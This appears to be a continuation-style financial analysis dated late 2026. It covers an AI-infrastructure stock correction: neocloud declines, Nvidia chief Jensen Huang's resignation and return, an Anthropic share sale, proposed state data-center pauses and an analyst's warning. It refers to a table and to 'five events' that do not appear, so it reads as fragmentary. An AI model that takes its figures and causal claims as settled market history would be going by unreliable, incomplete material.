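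By December 6 investors widely expected the Fed to raise its rate by a quarter point, to just over 4.1%, at its meeting on December 8 and 9. The ten-year government bond yield, which matters more for long data-center loans, had reached 5.08% on December 2, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Bob Schwartz of the consultancy Oxford Economics told Yicai that a half-point increase was almost out of the question and that he expected just one more increase in 2027. He warned that raising rates too far could expose the financial weakness of an industry that increasingly relied on private credit and circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers. The Fed was due to publish new economic forecasts with its decision, and a hint of several increases in 2027 would probably hurt indebted builders more than the December increase.

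### From the neocloud sell-off to the correction

The trouble began with companies too small to move the index. On September 25, the neocloud IREN fell 4% and CoreWeave fell 3%, at the end of a week in which two research firms published opposite opinions of the same shares (Moadel, 2026, *Neocloud Stocks Fall as Selling Extends After a Week of Research Notes*). The S&P 500 still closed at a record on October 6.

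Two days after that record, CoreWeave fell 7%, Nebius 6% and Oracle 5%, while most cloud software companies hardly moved. Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*, attributed the difference to how the companies had paid for their AI projects. That day fits Altmann's account better than any other that autumn, because investors turning away from technology stocks in general would have sold the software companies too.

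Nebius's shares fell 6% on October 22 even though Citi had given the company a new credit line that month, according to Moadel (2026) in *Nebius Declines 6% Despite Fresh Citi Financing*. A loan usually reassures shareholders, but this one was for less than a year, so they could also see how soon Nebius would need another. By November 6, CoreWeave and Nebius had both lost roughly half their value in a month, as Thoelcke (2026) calculated in *AI Cloud Crash Puts CoreWeave and Nebius on Sale*.

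The Democrats swept the midterm elections on November 3, and several newly elected governors had proposed pausing data-center projects. In *Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify* (Rennison, 2026), *The New York Times* reported that investors had first questioned whether future profits would justify so much debt-fueled building. They then also began to worry about possible new obstacles to construction and about supply-chain shortages that showed up in company results.

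Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, after weeks of press reports about his private life had raised national-security concerns. The shares fell about 14% that day before recovering part of the loss, according to Revell (2026), *Nvidia loses its 'Godfather of AI' and now faces first big test*. By then Nvidia's market value had dropped by more than $1 trillion, to around $4 trillion, since the first press report in October. Cameron (2026), in *What Nvidia's share price could look like without Jensen Huang*, pointed out that technology shares were falling anyway because of the elections and fears of slower AI spending.

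Anthropic's shares began trading a week later, on November 19. The company had sold a little under 6% of itself, raising $81.34 billion at a valuation of $1.414 trillion. The shares rose 17% on the first day and fell about 9% on the second, which left them about 6% above the offer price.

The share sale is some evidence against a financing shortage, because shareholders had just given one AI company, Anthropic, more than the $70 billion it must pay for computing and infrastructure over 12 months. That is good news for lenders that financed the data centers Anthropic rents. The sale did little for other AI shares, and may have hurt them if funds sold some of them to buy Anthropic. SpaceX also raised $32 billion of debt, but had to offer a yield of 8.3%. Luke Lango, an independent technology analyst, thought this showed the "capital spigot" closing for weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave and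 Nebius.

The sell-off peaked on Friday, November 20. The S&P 500 lost 3.7% and closed just above 6,900, more than 10% below its October record, a correction. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3%, wiping out its gains for the year, according to CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout*. Micron, Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD each lost roughly 12% to 14%. Taiwan's stock index, dominated by the company that makes most advanced AI chips, finished its worst week since 1997.

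Earlier in the day the selling had looked more orderly. Just before one o'clock, Lango wrote that money was "leaving tech, not the market", since the Dow Jones Industrial Average and the equal-weighted S&P 500 were both up. By the close, the Dow was in a correction too, according to *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which also reported Lango's note. Only a day before, Rajadhyaksha had described investors moving from AI into other sectors. That afternoon, the rotation gave way to the kind of general selling he had said would follow if the AI trade unraveled.

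Chip shares were close to a more serious threshold. MarketWatch reported that by November 19 the main chip index was 34% below its June peak. A further 9% fall would bring the decline to 40%, which Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash. Given the losses at the biggest chip makers on November 20, the index probably came near that level or passed it, but a low that lasted a few days would not show up in their monthly data.

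Share prices rose quickly after Huang returned. Nvidia's board voted unanimously on November 23 to reinstate him, less than two weeks after he resigned, and said that input from the US government had made it confident he posed no national-security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). That week was the S&P 500's best since April 2025 (Heffernan, 2026, *The Week Ahead, 30 November 2026*), and the best for Nvidia's shares in three and a half years. By December 1 the index stood at 7,404, about 7% above its low, and it had lost only 3.1% over the whole of November.

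The recovery stalled within days. Nvidia shares fell more than 3% on December 2, when members of Congress said Huang's explanations had not convinced them. They fell another 7.8% on December 4 on reports that the company would miss the deadline for its quarterly financial filing. Yicai attributes the delay to a serious weakness in Nvidia's internal controls. The S&P 500 ended the week at 7,297, still at least 5% below its record.

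### The proposals to halt data centers

Barclays estimated in November that 70% to 80% of the data center capacity due to be added in the US in 2027 was already under construction, so the governors' proposals posed little danger to that year's supply. Suppose developers plan to open 100 equal-sized data centers in 2027 and have started building 75. If states with a third of the remaining 25 impose a pause that lasts all year, the country loses about eight. If every state did, it would lose 25.

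The estimate depends on governors leaving half-built sites alone. That seems likely, since stopping one would put construction workers out of work and invite lawsuits. Most newly elected governors also don't take office until January, and some will need their legislature's consent, so investors in November were reacting to campaign promises.

Construction already under way gives less protection against a shortage of money. A neocloud can have every permit it needs and still leave a building empty because no lender will finance the chips. Barclays's figure of 70% to 80% is therefore much more reassuring about politics than about Altmann's concern.

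A pause would reduce capacity due in 2028 by more. If developers had started only 20 of that year's 100 data centers when the rules took effect, the same pause in the same states would keep about 27 from opening that year. 金融界 lists a larger effect after 2027 among the risks in Barclays's report. The bank expects 2028 additions outside China to be roughly flat, so a loss on that scale in the United States could make them fall.

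The proposals could reduce chip makers' 2027 profits while hardly changing the capacity that opens that year. The hyperscalers' 2027 capex is weighted toward the end of the year, and some of it will pay for equipment for sites that open later. If those sites lose their permits in the spring, the hyperscalers can postpone the orders in the autumn.

Building abroad could also become harder. On November 20 President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. If the tax and the state pauses both took effect, companies would probably concentrate construction in the states that still allowed it, and pay more there for land and power. Neither was law in early December, but together they weaken the argument that foreign demand would make up for restrictions at home.

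Restrictions are also the only event in the table that would help some AI companies. If governors block new data centers, existing ones become scarcer and their owners can charge more. The owners' lenders would also be safer, because the buildings would be worth more in a bankruptcy. Rajadhyaksha had this in mind when he suggested that delays might spare technology companies from overbuilding. Companies that sell chips and servers would bear the cost.

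### Testing Altmann's warning

Altmann called neoclouds an early warning on October 28, and the S&P 500 was in a correction 23 days later. He deserves some credit for the warning, since many investors still treated neoclouds' borrowing as a problem for neoclouds alone. But part of his forecast described what was already happening, because neoclouds' shares had begun to slide a month before he spoke and the index had peaked three weeks before.

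Chip shares peaked in June, three months before the neocloud selling, so the declines did not simply start with the neoclouds and spread to everyone else. Barclays found that the valuation of technology shares, weighted equally rather than by size, fell 29% relative to the index in the five months to November 9. That fall began in early June, when CoreWeave could still sell plain bonds at under 10%. Investors' doubts about chip profits may have helped to frighten the neoclouds' lenders, rather than the other way around.

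The timing also suggests that Nvidia set off the decline. The S&P 500 fell for seven straight sessions through November 20, its longest losing streak since February 2020. The streak began on November 12, the day Huang resigned. The market had risen the day before, even though neocloud shares had already fallen by half.

The fall in Nvidia's own shares directly caused less than a quarter of the S&P 500's decline. The index ended November 20 at least 770 points below its record. One point corresponds to about $8.5 billion of market value, so the $1 trillion that Nvidia had lost by November 12 took roughly 118 points off the index, and its fall on November 20 took off about 60 more. Nvidia's troubles could have done much more harm indirectly, by making investors nervous about every company that buys or finances its chips.

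Huang's return is a rough test of what caused the last stage of the fall. It didn't improve any neocloud's credit, yet the stock market had its best week in more than a year and a half. If a shortage of finance had been the main cause, his reinstatement should have mattered less. The market may have been due for a bounce after such a steep drop, so his return may not explain all of the gain. CoreWeave's plain bonds still yielded about 16% on December 1, slightly more than in October. Shares recovered while the weakest borrowers' credit did not, which suggests that two separate problems had overlapped in November.

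Venu Krishna's December 1 report put more weight on credit and on how heavily investors had crowded into AI. According to 金融界's summary, he also warned that capex and borrowing were close to the limit of what investors would tolerate. The elections and Nvidia fit this account as shocks to an already strained market. The account is plausible, but the same shocks might have caused a correction in any market that had risen so far.

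None of the five events had clearly happened by early December. Weak revenue came closest, after OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months. No large neocloud was known to have missed a payment, and Alphabet, Anthropic and SpaceX had all found investors for very large sales of shares or debt. Altmann's warning held up well on share prices, but much less well on the rest of the build-out running short of money.

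Investors had become more cautious. They put a net $124 billion into American money-market funds, which hold very safe short-term debt, in the week to early December, the most since April 2020. They withdrew about $1.1 billion from technology funds. But Lango thought sellers were "running out of ammunition", because bad headlines had stopped producing new lows. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman expected a year-end rally once the Fed made its plans clear.

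History seemed to give the optimists some support, but from very few cases. The S&P 500 had fallen in both October and November only ten times since 1943, and it rose every time in the following December, by 4% on average. December is usually a good month for shares anyway. If the index rises in three Decembers out of four, the chance of it rising in all of ten Decembers picked at random is about 6%.

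Emmanuel Cau, another Barclays strategist, was more cautious. He told clients that investors had already cut their positions heavily, which made shares more attractive in the short term than before. But he had not yet seen capitulation, when investors rush to sell at any price, as they usually do around a major low. On the bubble chart, capitulation comes well after denial.
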